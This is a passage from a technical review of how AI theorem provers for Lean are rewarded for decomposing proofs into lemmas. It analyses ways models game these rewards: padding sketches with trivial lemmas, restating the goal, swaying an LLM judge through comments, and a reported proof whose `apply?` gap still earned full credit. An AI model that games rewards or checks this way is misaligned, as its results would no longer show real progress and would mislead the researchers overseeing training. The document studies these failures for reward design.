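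The developers tested the score on decompositions written by people. Of 14 theorems about the correctness of programs or similar procedures, nine had a decomposition that scored above 0. The decompositions of the other 18 theorems all scored 0, including those of ten theorems from pure mathematics, such as Lagrange's theorem. The developers conclude that the score isn't a general measure of whether a mathematical decomposition is good. They argue that it suits program verification better because a postcondition often unfolds into many operators, while a useful lemma isolates one simpler property.

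Under this reward, a model would earn the same for the standard decomposition of Lagrange's theorem as for nonsense. The first stage of training has the same bias, because the developers kept only example decompositions with a positive score.

A better estimate of a lemma's difficulty would take into account the definitions behind the names it uses. *Planning to Hammer* (Zhang, Di and colleagues, 2026) does this in Quarry, a system for the proof assistant Rocq. Quarry also ranks decompositions before proving their lemmas, assuming that a decomposition is as hard as its hardest lemma. Its difficulty estimate includes both the logical complexity of a lemma's statement and the computational complexity of the definitions the lemma mentions, so giving a complicated function a short name should do less to lower the estimate.

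Quarry uses an estimate because trying to prove every lemma in every candidate could use up the ten minutes allowed for a theorem. It sends lemmas to CoqHammer, an automatic proof search tool that can take up to 30 seconds on each. On three benchmarks, Quarry proved 55%, 52% and 16% of the theorems, between 7 and 13 percentage points more than the strongest competing system. But it uses the estimate only to guide its search, so these results don't show how accurate the estimate would remain if a model were trained to maximize it.

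### What training on the score achieved

Goedel-Code-Prover does train on its score. The developers first trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate 281,000 decompositions and 151,000 lemma proofs written by larger models. They then applied GRPO to the decompositions, with S as the reward. During this stage, the system also tries to prove the proposed lemmas, using a larger model if the first attempts fail, and the prover learns to imitate the successful proofs.

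The results of those attempts don't affect the decomposition's reward, so it keeps its full score even if neither model can prove one of its lemmas. The trainer could have used the results to correct the reward, at least for lemmas that the models sometimes prove.

According to the project page for *Goedel-Code-Prover*, the model generates several decompositions of each goal at test time, and the system expands the best-scoring one that passes the checks. A bad score can waste time but can't produce a false proof, because Lean still has to accept the finished result.

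Goedel-Code-Prover proved 62.0% of 427 tasks from three benchmarks (68.8% on Verina, 54.0% on Clever and 62.3% on AlgoVeri). The strongest competing model proved 23.8%. This comparison is between whole systems, and the developers note that they didn't match the amount of computation. The other models made 128 separate attempts at a complete proof, while Goedel-Code-Prover had 30 minutes of search per run and could revise its proofs using Lean's error messages.

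The two checks rejected a large share of what the model proposed:

| Benchmark | Runs in which quickcheck refuted a lemma | Splits in which Lean rejected the proof of the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Verina | 46.4% | 59.4% |
| Clever | 31.8% | 44.9% |
| AlgoVeri | 32.6% | 52.8% |

The first column counts whole runs and the second counts splits within the surviving runs, so the two can't be added. False lemmas and faulty arguments were common even after training. The figures don't measure how many accepted decompositions restated the goal.

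Another experiment on Verina swapped parts of the system for larger general-purpose models:

| Model that proposes lemmas | Model that proves them | Tasks proved |
|---|---|---|
| None (direct proof) | Gemini-3-Flash | 26.4% |
| GPT-5.2-Pro | Gemini-3-Flash | 54.4% |
| Goedel-Code-Prover | Gemini-3-Flash | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.2-Pro | Goedel-Code-Prover | 59.2% |
| Goedel-Code-Prover | Goedel-Code-Prover | 68.7% |

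The largest gain came from decomposing the problem at all, which GPT-5.2-Pro did without having trained on the score. Replacing GPT-5.2-Pro with the trained model added 3.8 points when Gemini-3-Flash proved the lemmas and 9.5 points when Goedel-Code-Prover did. But the trained model had also learned to imitate hundreds of thousands of examples, so these additional points can't all be attributed to the reward.

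Reinforcement learning added 1.1 to 3.2 percentage points over imitation alone. The upper figure would amount to only about six of Verina's 189 tasks, and it comes from a single training run, so some of it could be chance. The reinforcement learning stage also included new lemma proofs to imitate and a growing set of practice problems, so the decomposition reward itself may account for only part of the gain.

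The average raw score, d̄ (lower is better), improved much more, falling from 282 to 185 on Verina, from 437 to 329 on Clever and from 271 to 196 on AlgoVeri. If most of that change came from reinforcement learning, the model got far better at writing short lemmas but only slightly better at producing provable ones. The published averages can't confirm this because they don't separate the two stages of training.

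### What the correlation can show

The main evidence for the score itself is that it predicts whether the system will prove a task. On Verina, its AUROC was 0.903, which means that a randomly chosen task the system proved has a better score than a randomly chosen task it didn't prove about 90% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Better scores were also associated with success in the training data.

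But the 0.903 figure compares different tasks, whereas GRPO compares different decompositions of the same task. Suppose half the tasks are easy and have 20 operators, while the other half are hard and have 200. Any reasonable split of an easy task will leave fewer operators than any split of a hard one. The score would then predict success perfectly, even if the choice of split made no difference. The latest version of *Goedel-Code-Prover* strengthens this concern by specifying that the figure is for the raw score. Unlike the training reward, the raw score isn't divided by the size of the theorem, so it partly measures the size of the original task.

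A more direct test would take several decompositions of each theorem, try to prove all of their lemmas, and check whether the higher-scoring decompositions succeed more often.

Even a strong correlation within each theorem might not survive training. Before training, short lemmas may usually be easy ones, because the model writes them when it has found a real simplification. Once shortness is rewarded, training also favors lemmas that are short for other reasons, such as a convenient name for a complicated function. Measuring the correlation again after training would help detect this, but showing that the score is a good training target requires training on it and counting the extra theorems proved. The closest available evidence is the modest gain of 1.1 to 3.2 points.

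The released model's instructions encourage the same behavior as the reward. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in the model card *Goedel-Code-Prover-8B*, tell users to ask for the "smallest possible lemmas", each ideally involving a single basic operation. Finished proofs contain 14 lemmas on average. Proofs about programs do need many small facts, so this average isn't in itself a sign of padding, but neither the instructions nor the score would discourage a model from splitting more finely than necessary.

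### A model as judge in Seed-Prover 1.5

*Seed-Prover 1.5* (ByteDance Seed AI4Math, 2025) uses a language model to detect lemmas that merely restate the theorem in another form. One model writes a proof in ordinary language, and the sketch model turns it into a Lean sketch. A Lean prover trained with an outcome-only reward then tries to prove or refute each lemma.

If the Lean prover can't prove or refute a lemma, the system gives that lemma its own informal proof and sketch, and the process repeats. If the prover refutes a lemma, the sketch model has to revise the sketch. If a lemma only restates the goal, the system spends its attempts on the same problem again one level down. When Kung and colleagues removed the model that reviewed an agent's decompositions, the agent repeated such a split until its budget ran out.

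The reward for the sketch model is

$$R = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if there are at least 3 lemmas, Lean accepts the sketch, and the judge's score is at least 0.7} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Before the judge scores a sketch, the system uses an informal prover to check whether each lemma is true, and rejects the whole sketch if it finds any lemma false. The developers found that this takes less compute than refuting lemmas formally. It also works on statements about integrals and infinite sums, which random testing with quickcheck handles badly. But quickcheck produces a counterexample when it refutes a lemma, while the informal prover is a language model and can reject a true lemma or accept a false one.

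Many of the false lemmas the judge looks for result from Lean's conventions. In Lean, dividing by 0 gives 0, and so does subtracting 3 from 2 in the natural numbers. A statement that looks right to a mathematician can therefore be false, so the prompt includes notes on these cases. At least one note is wrong. It gives the "extended cardinality" of an infinite set as 0, but in Lean's mathematics library it is infinity, and only the ordinary cardinality is 0. A judge that relied on this note might reject a true lemma about infinite sets.

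### The judge's instructions

The aim is that all the lemmas should be true and that the hardest one should be easier than the theorem. The judge's prompt, which the developers published in full, begins with grounds for rejecting a sketch outright. Several of them match the suspect moves in the padded sketch of the divisibility theorem:

| Lemma | How the instructions apply |
|---|---|
| `pos_copy` | Rejected, because it restates a hypothesis |
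| `side_fact` | Rejected as trivial, because `rfl` proves it |
| `reordered` | Rejected if the judge decides that it restates the whole goal without simplifying it |

The prompt also rules out a sketch that leaves the whole argument to a "wrapper" lemma. Such a sketch might state `by_two` and `by_three` but then prove the theorem by calling a third lemma that takes the first two as inputs and has the theorem itself as its conclusion. That lemma's proof is `sorry`, so the sketch gives no reason why divisibility by 2 and by 3 is enough. An operator count would also give this sketch a low score, but only the judge would identify the flaw.

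Each remaining sketch gets two scores, each out of 10. The first measures how well its structure matches an ideal plan, which the judge writes from the informal proof, and the second measures how much the lemmas simplify the search. Lemmas as hard as the theorem get 0 or 1 on the second score, and lemmas that only rename or rearrange things get 3 to 5. The judge combines the two scores and multiplies the result by the fraction of valid lemmas that the main proof uses. For example, a sketch with a combined score of 8 drops to 6 if its main proof uses only three of its four valid lemmas.

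The reward's threshold of 0.7 presumably corresponds to 7 on this scale. Whether a sketch near the threshold passes can depend on how the two marks are weighted, and the prompt is inconsistent about this. It first gives them equal weight, but its formula then gives structure 40% and the lemmas 60%. A sketch with 8 for structure and 6 for its lemmas would score 7.0 with equal weights but 6.8 with the formula. The reward is either +1 or −1, so the sketch would get +1 in the first case and −1 in the second.

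Such a blunt reward makes some sense because, once a sketch passes, the model gains nothing from a higher score and so has less incentive to find whatever the judge scores highest. The drawback is that a sketch just below the threshold gets the same −1 as one that Lean rejects. When every sketch for a theorem fails, the rewards again provide no signal, which is the problem partial credit was supposed to fix, although passing the judge should be much easier than proving the theorem.

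### What a minimum of three lemmas invites

The requirement of at least three lemmas is meant to encourage enough decomposition. It rules out a sketch whose only lemma restates the goal, but it also rules out many good sketches. The split into `by_two` and `by_three` has only two lemmas, so it would earn −1 however highly the judge rated it. A proof by induction with one lemma for the base case and one for the inductive step would also earn −1, as would a proof that relies on a single well-chosen stronger statement.

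The model can get around the minimum by adding a lemma. For the divisibility theorem, it could add the fact that any number divisible by 2 and by 3 is divisible by 6. This lemma is true and relevant, and the main proof can use it, but it saves almost no work because `omega` could already do this step in one line. The judge would probably allow it, because the prompt makes an exception for useful facts that a single tactic can prove. The model could instead split `by_three` into cases, which might help, but the reward would treat the two sketches alike if both passed.

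The sample sketch in *Seed-Prover 1.5* has a similar mixture. It is for a problem from the 1999 Putnam competition, which asks for a proof that a polynomial that is never negative is a sum of squares of polynomials. The sketch has five lemmas:

- The zero polynomial is a sum of squares.
- Any other such polynomial can be written as h²q, where q is always positive.
- Every polynomial that is always positive is a sum of two squares.
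- If q is a sum of two squares, then so is h²q.
- A sum of two squares has the form that the theorem asks for.

Most of the mathematics is in the second and third lemmas. The other three are routine and could be included directly in the main proof. The sketch would then have two lemmas and earn −1, although the two hard parts would be the same. The lemma count is therefore a poor measure of how far a sketch has divided the difficulty, though all five lemmas have some use and separating routine steps may well help the prover.

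Adding many lemmas is risky, however, because the sketch fails if the judge rejects even one. If the judge wrongly rejected 5% of good lemmas independently, a sketch with five good lemmas would pass about 77% of the time, and one with ten about 60%. The reward therefore encourages the model to write up to three lemmas and gives it some reason not to write many more.

### What a judge adds and risks

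Unlike an operator count, the judge can detect that a short lemma contains the whole problem, that a long one is routine, or that a lemma like `reordered` restates the goal. Some judgment of this kind seems necessary on mathematics, where the operator count scored all ten human decompositions 0.

The risk is that the sketch model learns what persuades the judge, since it writes the lemma names and comments that the judge reads. In the sample sketch, the first lemma has a hypothesis it doesn't need, and a comment explains that it was "added … for consistency". The comment is harmless, and nothing suggests that it was written to influence the judge. But comments don't affect Lean's verdict, so they can affect the reward only through the judge. Removing comments and giving the lemmas neutral names before judging would prevent the model from influencing the judge this way.

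The judge also rejects a sketch whose strategy contradicts the informal proof, even if the sketch's strategy would work better. This keeps the sketch model close to an argument that another model has already worked out, but the reward then partly measures how faithfully the sketch model translates the informal proof.

A judge's errors can do less damage if no model is trained to raise its scores. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) uses a judge only to guide a search. This critic model rates each proposed subgoal five times, and the system averages the ratings and adds the share of proof attempts that Lean accepts. The search can therefore give a promising subgoal more attempts before any proof of the theorem succeeds. With 32 attempts per problem, it solved 26 of 659 PutnamBench problems, compared with 18 for independent attempts by the same prover. The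 critic may still overrate a subgoal, but the models stay fixed, so the prover doesn't learn to produce more like it.

The results reported for Seed-Prover 1.5 don't show how much the sketch reward contributed. The full system solved 580 of 660 problems on PutnamBench, while its Lean prover alone solved 359. On FATE-H, a set of 100 graduate-level algebra problems, the full system solved 80 and the prover alone solved 57. Besides the trained sketch model, the full system had informal proofs to follow, could split lemmas repeatedly, and used up to ten GPU-days per problem. Its developers report no comparison with an untrained sketch model, or with one trained without the judge or the three-lemma minimum.

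## Experiments that train on subgoals but keep the reward all-or-nothing

A trainer can also use subgoals without giving any credit for an unfinished proof. Each subgoal becomes a separate training problem with a pass-or-fail reward. If the prover proves `by_two` but fails on `by_three`, it receives a reward for the `by_two` problem and nothing for the divisibility theorem.

ProD-RL also gave credit for proving lemmas, but its prover wrote the lemmas itself. In the experiments in this section, the problems come from human proofs, another model or earlier failed attempts, and a proof sketch with a gap gets no reward.

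### An early attempt in HOL Light

In *HOLIST*, Bansal, Loos and colleagues (2019) tried a simple version of subgoal training with DeepHOL, a prover for the proof assistant HOL Light. In each training round, DeepHOL attempted 2,000 randomly chosen theorems and trained on the proofs it found. In one variant, it could instead pick any intermediate goal from the proofs in the training set. Bansal and colleagues hoped that solving subgoals separately would help the prover learn longer proofs.

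| Version | Training theorems proved | Validation theorems proved |
|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | 5,679 (55.7%) | 36.3% |
| Loop that picks supporting theorems to suit the tactic | 5,518 (54.1%) | 38.9% |
| Loop on subgoals | 1,988 (19.5%) | Not reported |
| All three combined | 5,919 (58.0%) | Not reported |

The subgoal loop did far worse, and Bansal and colleagues called their implementation naive. The two libraries they used contain about 533,000 proof states and only 19,000 theorems. If the loop picked evenly among the proof states, only about one problem in 28 was a whole theorem, or roughly 70 per round instead of 2,000, so it would have had far fewer chances to prove the theorems that the table counts.

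The training count is also a poor measure of how well a prover generalizes, since the second loop proved fewer training theorems than the first but more validation theorems. The ordinary loops used subgoals too, because every goal inside a proof that DeepHOL finished could become a training example. The result is therefore evidence against spreading attempts over random subgoals, but it provides little evidence about subgoals chosen more carefully.

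### How DeepSeek-Prover-V2 makes problems from a sketch

In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) use DeepSeek-V3, a large general-purpose language model, to choose subgoals. The model first plans the proof in ordinary language, then writes a Lean sketch made of `have` statements, each with `sorry` in place of a proof. A prover with 7 billion parameters tries to fill these gaps, because running the large model for the whole search would take too much compute.

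The system turns each `have` statement into a theorem in two forms. For the divisibility theorem, the step about 3 would become:

```lean
theorem three_alone (n : ℕ) (h : 0 < n) :
    3 ∣ n ^ 3 + 5 * n

theorem three_given_two (n : ℕ) (h : 0 < n)
    (h2 : 2 ∣ n ^ 3 + 5 * n) : 3 ∣ n ^ 3 + 5 * n
```

`three_alone` keeps only the original hypotheses, while `three_given_two` also adds the earlier subgoal as a premise. The system trains on both forms, but it uses the form with the added premise when trying to complete a sketch, since later steps often depend on earlier ones.

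The extra premise does nothing here, but in other sketches it can make a problem much easier or even meaningless. If DeepSeek-V3 had proposed a false first step, such as 0 = 1, the prover could derive every later subgoal from it and earn a full reward for each one used as a training problem. Leaving out the premises avoids this, but may make a subgoal too hard when it depends on the step before it.

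Training then uses expert iteration, and each round retries the problems that earlier rounds left unsolved. A proved subgoal can enter the training data even if the rest of its sketch is never proved.

The system turns a sketch into a full proof only when the prover has solved every subgoal. Ren and colleagues then selected theorems that the small prover couldn't prove directly but could prove through a sketch. They joined each assembled proof to DeepSeek-V3's informal reasoning, which gave them a few hundred examples of planning followed by proof. They used these examples as the starting point for reinforcement learning.

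That selection gives some protection against restated goals. If a sketch of the divisibility theorem depends on `reordered`, the small prover will usually fail on it for the same reason it failed on the theorem. The protection is weaker when the prover failed by chance and could succeed with more attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of proving a theorem and the prover gets 100 attempts. It fails 37% of the time. If a sketch then restates the theorem, another 100 attempts will succeed 63% of the time, and the useless sketch will be added to the examples to imitate.

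Padding passes more easily, because if a good sketch also includes `side_fact`, the prover proves it immediately and the assembled proof keeps it. The model then learns to imitate the padding along with the plan, even though the padding never received a separate reward.

### What the curriculum achieved

Ren and colleagues applied the subgoal curriculum to the 244 validation problems of miniF2F. It produced proofs of 220 (90.2%) during training. The final 671-billion-parameter model solved two more with 8,192 attempts at each remaining problem.

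The system trained on these problems and accumulated the 220 proofs over many rounds, so the figure doesn't measure performance on new theorems. On the separate miniF2F test set, the final model solved 82.4% of problems with 32 attempts each and 88.9% with 8,192.

Ren and colleagues don't report an ablation that keeps the same training but removes the subgoal problems, or one that uses only one of their two forms. The nearest comparison is between two ways of running the finished models. With 32 attempts, the large model solved 73.8% of the test problems when it wrote Lean code directly and 82.4% when it planned in ordinary language first. The small model went from 68.0% to 75.6%. But planning made the outputs about nine or ten times as long, and training for both modes had included the subgoal curriculum. The comparison therefore supports planning before a proof, but it doesn't show whether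 training on subgoals helps.

### The consistency reward

In the reinforcement learning stage, Ren and colleagues used GRPO with an outcome reward. They noticed that the model often planned one set of lemmas and then wrote a proof with a different structure. Early in training, they added a consistency reward that penalized final proofs for leaving out any planned `have` lemma.

Checking whether a proof is consistent with the plan differs from giving partial credit because it depends on whether the planned lemmas appear in the proof, not on whether the prover has proved them. Suppose the model plans `by_two` and `by_three`. A proof that includes both statements is consistent with the plan even if it fails to prove one of them. A correct proof that skips both and checks remainders modulo 6 directly is inconsistent with the plan.

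The consistency reward gives no bonus for extra lemmas, so it doesn't encourage the model to pad its plan. However, if the plan already contains `side_fact`, a proof that sensibly drops it loses reward. The model also writes the plan at this stage, so it could avoid the penalty by planning fewer lemmas. An outcome reward counteracts this only if the fuller plan helps the model finish proofs.

Ren and colleagues don't give a formula for the consistency reward, so it's unclear whether failed proofs could receive it. If they could, then in a group where every proof fails, only this reward would differ between attempts. GRPO would then train the model to follow its plan, whether or not the plan was good.

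They report that enforcing consistency improved accuracy in practice, especially on complex theorems with several steps. They don't give figures with and without it.

### A gap that earned full credit

An all-or-nothing reward still depends on the checker finding every gap. The 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 appeared to solve 13 PutnamBench problems that the much larger version couldn't. Ren and colleagues presented this as a skill discovered through reinforcement learning, because the proofs often used two particular library facts about cardinal numbers.

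One of the printed proofs counted as solving a problem about matrices, even though it has a gap. The goal is to show that ab ≤ n. The proof rewrites both sides in the notation of cardinal numbers, which leaves essentially the same inequality, and then calls `apply?`, a search command that suggests possible next steps and can leave the goal unproved. None of the written steps uses the key assumption that the matrix has orthogonal rows.

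*PhysProver* (2026) describes a physics prover trained from the same 7-billion-parameter model, also with a 1-or-0 reward. The reward is 0 for any proof that contains `sorry`, `admit` or `apply?`, to prevent reward hacking.

### Seed-Prover 1.5 and its stored lemmas

Besides its sketch model, Seed-Prover 1.5 has a Lean prover that writes its own lemmas but gets no reward for them. The prover submits lemmas to Lean one at a time, and the system stores each one that Lean accepts. The prover can then use a stored lemma without writing its proof again. It can also search Lean's mathematics library and run Python code. An attempt ends when Lean accepts the theorem or when the prover has used up its 28 tool calls or roughly 64,000 tokens. The reward is +1 for a complete proof and −1 for anything else.

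Storing a useful lemma makes the prover more likely to finish the proof, while a padding lemma uses up budget and earns no reward. *Seed-Prover 1.5* reports that during training the average number of tool calls fell from about 15 to 10 and the average attempt length from about 28,000 tokens to 17,000. Both would be expected to rise if the prover were learning to pad, though part of the drop may come from fewer failed attempts at the same lemmas.

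The training method may also give useful lemmas some credit indirectly. VAPO, the algorithm used here, trains a second model to estimate how well an attempt is going. If proving `by_two` raises that estimate, the steps that led to it can receive a positive advantage even if the attempt later fails. The credit then depends on how much the lemma improves the chance of a complete proof, which is what the product rule is meant to measure. But the second model is trained on the same all-or-nothing outcomes, so it has little to learn from when the prover never finishes a theorem.

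Over more than 1,000 training steps, the share of successful attempts rose from about 50% to nearly 90%. The prover also improved on 200 PutnamBench problems set aside to monitor progress, so it wasn't just memorizing the training problems. Its developers attribute the improvement to well-chosen training problems and the accuracy of Lean's proof checking.

The developers had removed problems that the starting model proved more than three times in a trial run, as well as those it couldn't prove under any kind of prompt. The prover therefore began with problems from which it could learn a lot through an outcome reward. The rise to 90% shows that such a reward can work very well under those conditions. We can't tell from this result what partial credit would have added, because the developers report no run that used it, and they had excluded the theorems where it should matter most.

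### Why Leanabell's null result says little about partial credit

The developers of Leanabell-Prover-V2 did test extra rewards against a plain outcome reward, with the same starting model. They mention five aspects of proof structure but define only three rewards:

| Reward added to success or failure | What it measures | miniF2F problems solved, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 68.4% |
| Tactic count | Number of proof steps | 69.2% |
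| Automation level | Average power of the tactics, from a fixed list | 68.0% |
| State change | Share of open goals that a tactic closes | 67.2% |

Only the state-change reward concerns subgoals. For a single tactic it is

$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{g_{\text{after}}}{g_{\text{before}}}\right)$$

where g is the number of open goals. A tactic that closes one of two goals scores 1/2, and a tactic that closes the only goal scores 1. Splitting a goal scores 0, however good the split is.

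However, the formula for the total reward in *Leanabell-Prover-V2* adds these bonuses only when the whole proof succeeds. If the prover proves `by_two` but fails on `by_three`, it gets the ordinary reward for failure. The experiment therefore compares ways of ranking finished proofs and doesn't test partial credit.

The differences are also small. Out of 244 problems, the state-change version solved about three fewer than the plain one, and the tactic-count version solved about two more. The developers intended the tactic-count version to encourage short proofs, but its formula, as printed, adds the number of tactics to the reward, so padding a successful proof with extra tactics would increase its reward.

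### What the suspect moves earn

When subgoals serve only as training problems, writing a lemma and proving it have separate effects. The table compares a lemma that the trainer has made into its own problem with the same lemma in a prover's unfinished proof. Both cases assume an outcome reward.

| Lemma | As a training problem | In the prover's own unfinished proof |
|---|---|---|
| `side_fact` or `pos_copy` | Full reward almost every time | Nothing, and it takes up space |
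| `reordered` | Full reward if proved, but as hard as the theorem | Nothing |
| `by_two` | Full reward if proved | Nothing, even if proved |

A prover can't increase its reward by proposing `side_fact`, so easy subgoals can at worst waste training. The drawback is that a sketch that needs only `by_three` to be complete earns no more than one made entirely of padding.

Training on subgoals still recovers much of the lost signal for proving. For example, a sketch might split a theorem that the prover proves once in a thousand attempts into two independent halves of equal difficulty. The prover would then prove each half in about 3.2% of attempts. A group of 32 attempts at the whole theorem contains a success about 3% of the time, but a group of 32 attempts at either half contains one about 64% of the time. If the sketch instead leaves nearly all the difficulty in one lemma, a group of attempts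 at that lemma contains a success only 3% or 4% of the time, so the split adds almost no signal.

*Spark-Prover-X1* (2025) reports that provers solved only half of more than 4 million synthetic statements. The developers had a language model write plans for the unsolved ones and added the resulting subgoals to Spark-Prover-X1's training data.

Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Goedel-Prover-V2*, take subgoals from the prover's failed proof attempts, using Lean's `extract_goal` tactic to turn the goals that remain open into separate theorems. An unproved `by_three` would be extracted, but not a `side_fact` the prover had already proved. An unproved lemma that only restates the goal would also be extracted, as a second copy of the original problem. Because some open goals can be false, Lin and colleagues also add the negation of each extracted statement. They don't report a version trained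 without the extracted goals.

### Whether easy subgoals still waste training

Easy subgoals can waste training in two ways. Under GRPO, 32 successful proofs of `side_fact` use computation but teach the prover nothing. Under expert iteration, those proofs may join the examples the model imitates. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 limits the waste by retrying only unsolved problems, so it soon stops attempting a trivial subgoal.

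Most systems also select problems by difficulty before or during reinforcement learning:

| System | Problems used |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | Challenging, but solvable by the starting model |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | Proved at least once and in at most 75% of attempts |
| Seed-Prover | Proved in at most a quarter of attempts |
| Leanabell-Prover-V2 | Proved in one eighth to one half of attempts |
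| NanoProof | All, but with less weight on theorems proved repeatedly or never |

An upper limit removes most padding without anyone having to decide whether a lemma is useful. It doesn't remove lemmas that are difficult but irrelevant, the kind of problem that didn't help in Bailey and colleagues' experiments. Lin and colleagues also use a language model to discard trivial or incorrect statements, but they describe this filter only for problems written in ordinary language, not for goals extracted from Lean.

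A lower limit removes theorems that the prover never proves, which saves computation but prevents the prover from learning from them directly. As provers improve, this can leave fewer problems in the useful range. Leanabell-Prover-V2 found 3,800 suitable problems for one starting model but only 1,700 for a stronger one, and ordinary reinforcement learning left the stronger model's miniF2F score unchanged at 75.6%. The paper suggests adding subgoals or partial proofs to the prompt for problems that the model never solves. Kripner and Straka's NanoProof attempts never-proved theorems less often instead of dropping them.

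*Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) also reports only modest gains from all-or-nothing reinforcement learning on hard problems, with eight attempts per problem. Its developers take this as a sign that earlier training on verified proofs had already taught the model most of what it needed. Another possible reason is that eight attempts are often too few to produce even one success.

### Comparisons between the systems

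None of these results can show whether training on subgoal problems works better than giving partial credit. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved far more competition problems than ProD-RL, but its main model is almost 100 times as large. The two also used different proof assistants, training data and amounts of search.

Even among systems that train on subgoals, the effects of model size and training data are hard to separate. Goedel-Prover-V2's 8-billion-parameter model solved 84.6% of miniF2F with 32 attempts per problem, compared with 82.4% for the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2. But Lin and colleagues first trained their models on proofs written by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, so the smaller model had learned from the larger one. They also used self-correction data and a different reinforcement learning setup. With these other differences, the two-point lead can't be credited to extracting goals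 from failed proofs.

Search complicates the comparison between the two Seed-Provers. The later prover solved 359 PutnamBench problems on its own, with less computation than the earlier system used to solve 331 in its medium setting. Both trained with outcome rewards, but the later prover had new tools, stored lemmas and much more training. Kim and Yun come closest to a controlled test by comparing training with and without tactic scores, but they didn't include subgoals as separate problems.

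## Restated goals and padding seen in working systems, and the filters against them

We can calculate which useless lemmas a scoring rule would reward, but not whether provers write them. Provers do write them, even in systems that don't reward them. There is much less evidence that a reward made a prover write more of them.

### How LEAP went round in a circle

Kung and colleagues built LEAP, an agent that uses a general-purpose language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, without training it as a prover. LEAP first tries to prove a goal directly. If that fails, it plans a decomposition in ordinary language and turns the plan into a Lean sketch. Lean checks that the lemmas imply the goal, and a language model then judges whether the lemmas are relevant, make the problem easier, and offer a plausible route to a proof. If the model rejects them, LEAP backtracks and tries something else.

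To see what the reviewer contributes, Kung and colleagues removed it and ran the agent on problem A5 of the 2025 Putnam competition. One of the failed searches went through three statements:

1. Two sets of permutations, `PermsA` and `PermsB`, have the same number of elements.
2. Two other sets, which come from unfolding the definitions of `PermsA` and `PermsB`, have the same number of elements.
3. `PermsA` and `PermsB` have the same number of elements.

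The agent derived the first statement from the second by rewriting both counts, and the second from the third by reversing those rewrites. It left the third as `sorry`. The third statement is identical to the first except for its name, so the two steps were valid but made no progress. The agent treated the third statement as a new goal and repeated the same decomposition until it had used up its search budget.

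The same thing could happen with the divisibility theorem. A prover could replace "6 divides n³ + 5n" with "n³ + 5n = 6k for some k", which is what "divides" means, and then change it back. Lean would accept both steps, since both are correct.

LEAP also checks that no goal depends on itself, but this check apparently missed the old statement under its new name. Kripner and Straka's filter for NanoProof, which compares goals as text and ignores names, should be enough to catch this loop without a language model. But each new goal has to be compared with every earlier goal on the path, because the third statement differs from its immediate parent.

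The full system proved A5 within two attempts, and the version without a reviewer failed in all eight of its attempts. If the full system succeeds about half the time, eight failures in a row would have a 0.4% chance of happening by luck. But that success rate is a rough estimate from two attempts, and if the true rate is one in five, the chance is 17%.

A5 is also an extreme case. LEAP used roughly 28 million tokens on all twelve Putnam problems, about 10 million of them on A5. Kung and colleagues tested the reviewer only on this problem. They describe the loop as representative but don't count how many of the eight attempts contained one. The experiment shows that an agent can restate its goal repeatedly, but it gives little idea of how common this is.

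The agent restated the goal even though nothing rewarded it for doing so, and a carelessly written partial-credit reward would reinforce this behavior. The proof of the second statement contains no `sorry` of its own, because the gap is in the third statement. A trainer that checked only each lemma's own proof would count the second statement as proved, and would make the same mistake each time the agent repeated the loop.

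A trainer could use a reviewer like LEAP's as a reward, much as Seed-Prover 1.5 uses its judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a risk of training on such scores, though not in theorem proving. The trained model beat its starting version when judges scored answers against a list of criteria, but lost when similar judges compared overall quality without the list. Using stronger judges during training narrowed the gap but didn't close it, because the model could satisfy every criterion while getting worse in ways the list didn't cover.

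### Repeated and easy subgoals in published sketches

A sketch can restate the theorem and contain padding at the same time. Davis (2025), in *Gödel's Poetry*, describes a system that asks GPT-5 for a sketch when a direct proof fails. His main example is the theorem that there are infinitely many primes, stated as "for every n there is a prime larger than n". The printed sketch has five subgoals:

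| Subgoal | What it states |
|---|---|
| `prod_primes_def` | For every n, some number P equals the product of the primes up to n |
| `choose_P` | The same statement again |
| `prime_divisor_exists` | If P is that product, P + 1 has a prime divisor |
| `divisor_gt_n` | Any such prime divisor is larger than n |
| `conclusion` | For every n there is a prime larger than n |

The first two are trivial because one can take P to be the product. The third and fourth are the two real steps of Euclid's proof. The last is the theorem itself, and the main proof consists of citing it.

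How bad this is depends on whether the prover can use the other four subgoals as hypotheses when it proves `conclusion`. If it can, it only has to combine them, which takes a few lines. If it can't, it has to prove the original theorem from scratch. Davis's system extracts each subgoal "with appropriate context", which suggests that it includes the hypotheses, but the example doesn't show the extracted statements.

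Under the fraction rule, proving the two trivial subgoals would already earn 0.4. Deleting unneeded lemmas, as ProD-RL does, would remove the first four subgoals, including the useful ones, and leave only the restated theorem, because the main proof cites nothing else.

A milder case is the same paper's first example, a proof by Goedel-Prover-V2 that the sum of two even numbers is even. The prover restates the whole goal in a single `have`, proves it there, and finishes by citing it. This does no harm in a complete proof. But Goedel-Prover-V2 had no reward for stating subgoals, so a trainer who added one would be starting with a model that already restates goals.

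Davis relies on instructions and a depth limit to keep sketches useful. The instructions call for lemmas that are simpler than the theorem but not trivial, and this sketch breaks both conditions. The depth limit stops the system after 20 levels of decomposition and sends it back to try a different split higher up. The limit eventually ends a loop like LEAP's, but only after the system has used compute on it.

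*Towards Solving More Challenging IMO Problems via Decoupled Reasoning and Proving* (2025) similarly prompts the model to avoid trivial splits, such as a mechanical division into two cases, unless they are a real part of the argument. *Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) has a separate model judge the plan before a sketch is written. This model estimates how hard each step will be to write in Lean and looks for any that is disproportionately hard, which directly tests for decompositions that leave all the difficulty in one gap.

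Such a test can be too strict, as one of LEAP's own sketches shows. The problem gives a sequence of integers c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on, with c₀ not zero, and asks for a number k such that the polynomial c₀ + c₁x + … + cₖxᵏ has fewer than k real roots. LEAP sets K = c₁² − 2c₀c₂ and takes k to be the larger of 2 and K + 1. Its sketch has four lemmas:

- If the polynomial has at least k real roots, it has exactly k, and its degree is k.
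- In that case, k is at most K.
- The chosen k is at least 2.
- The chosen k is greater than K.

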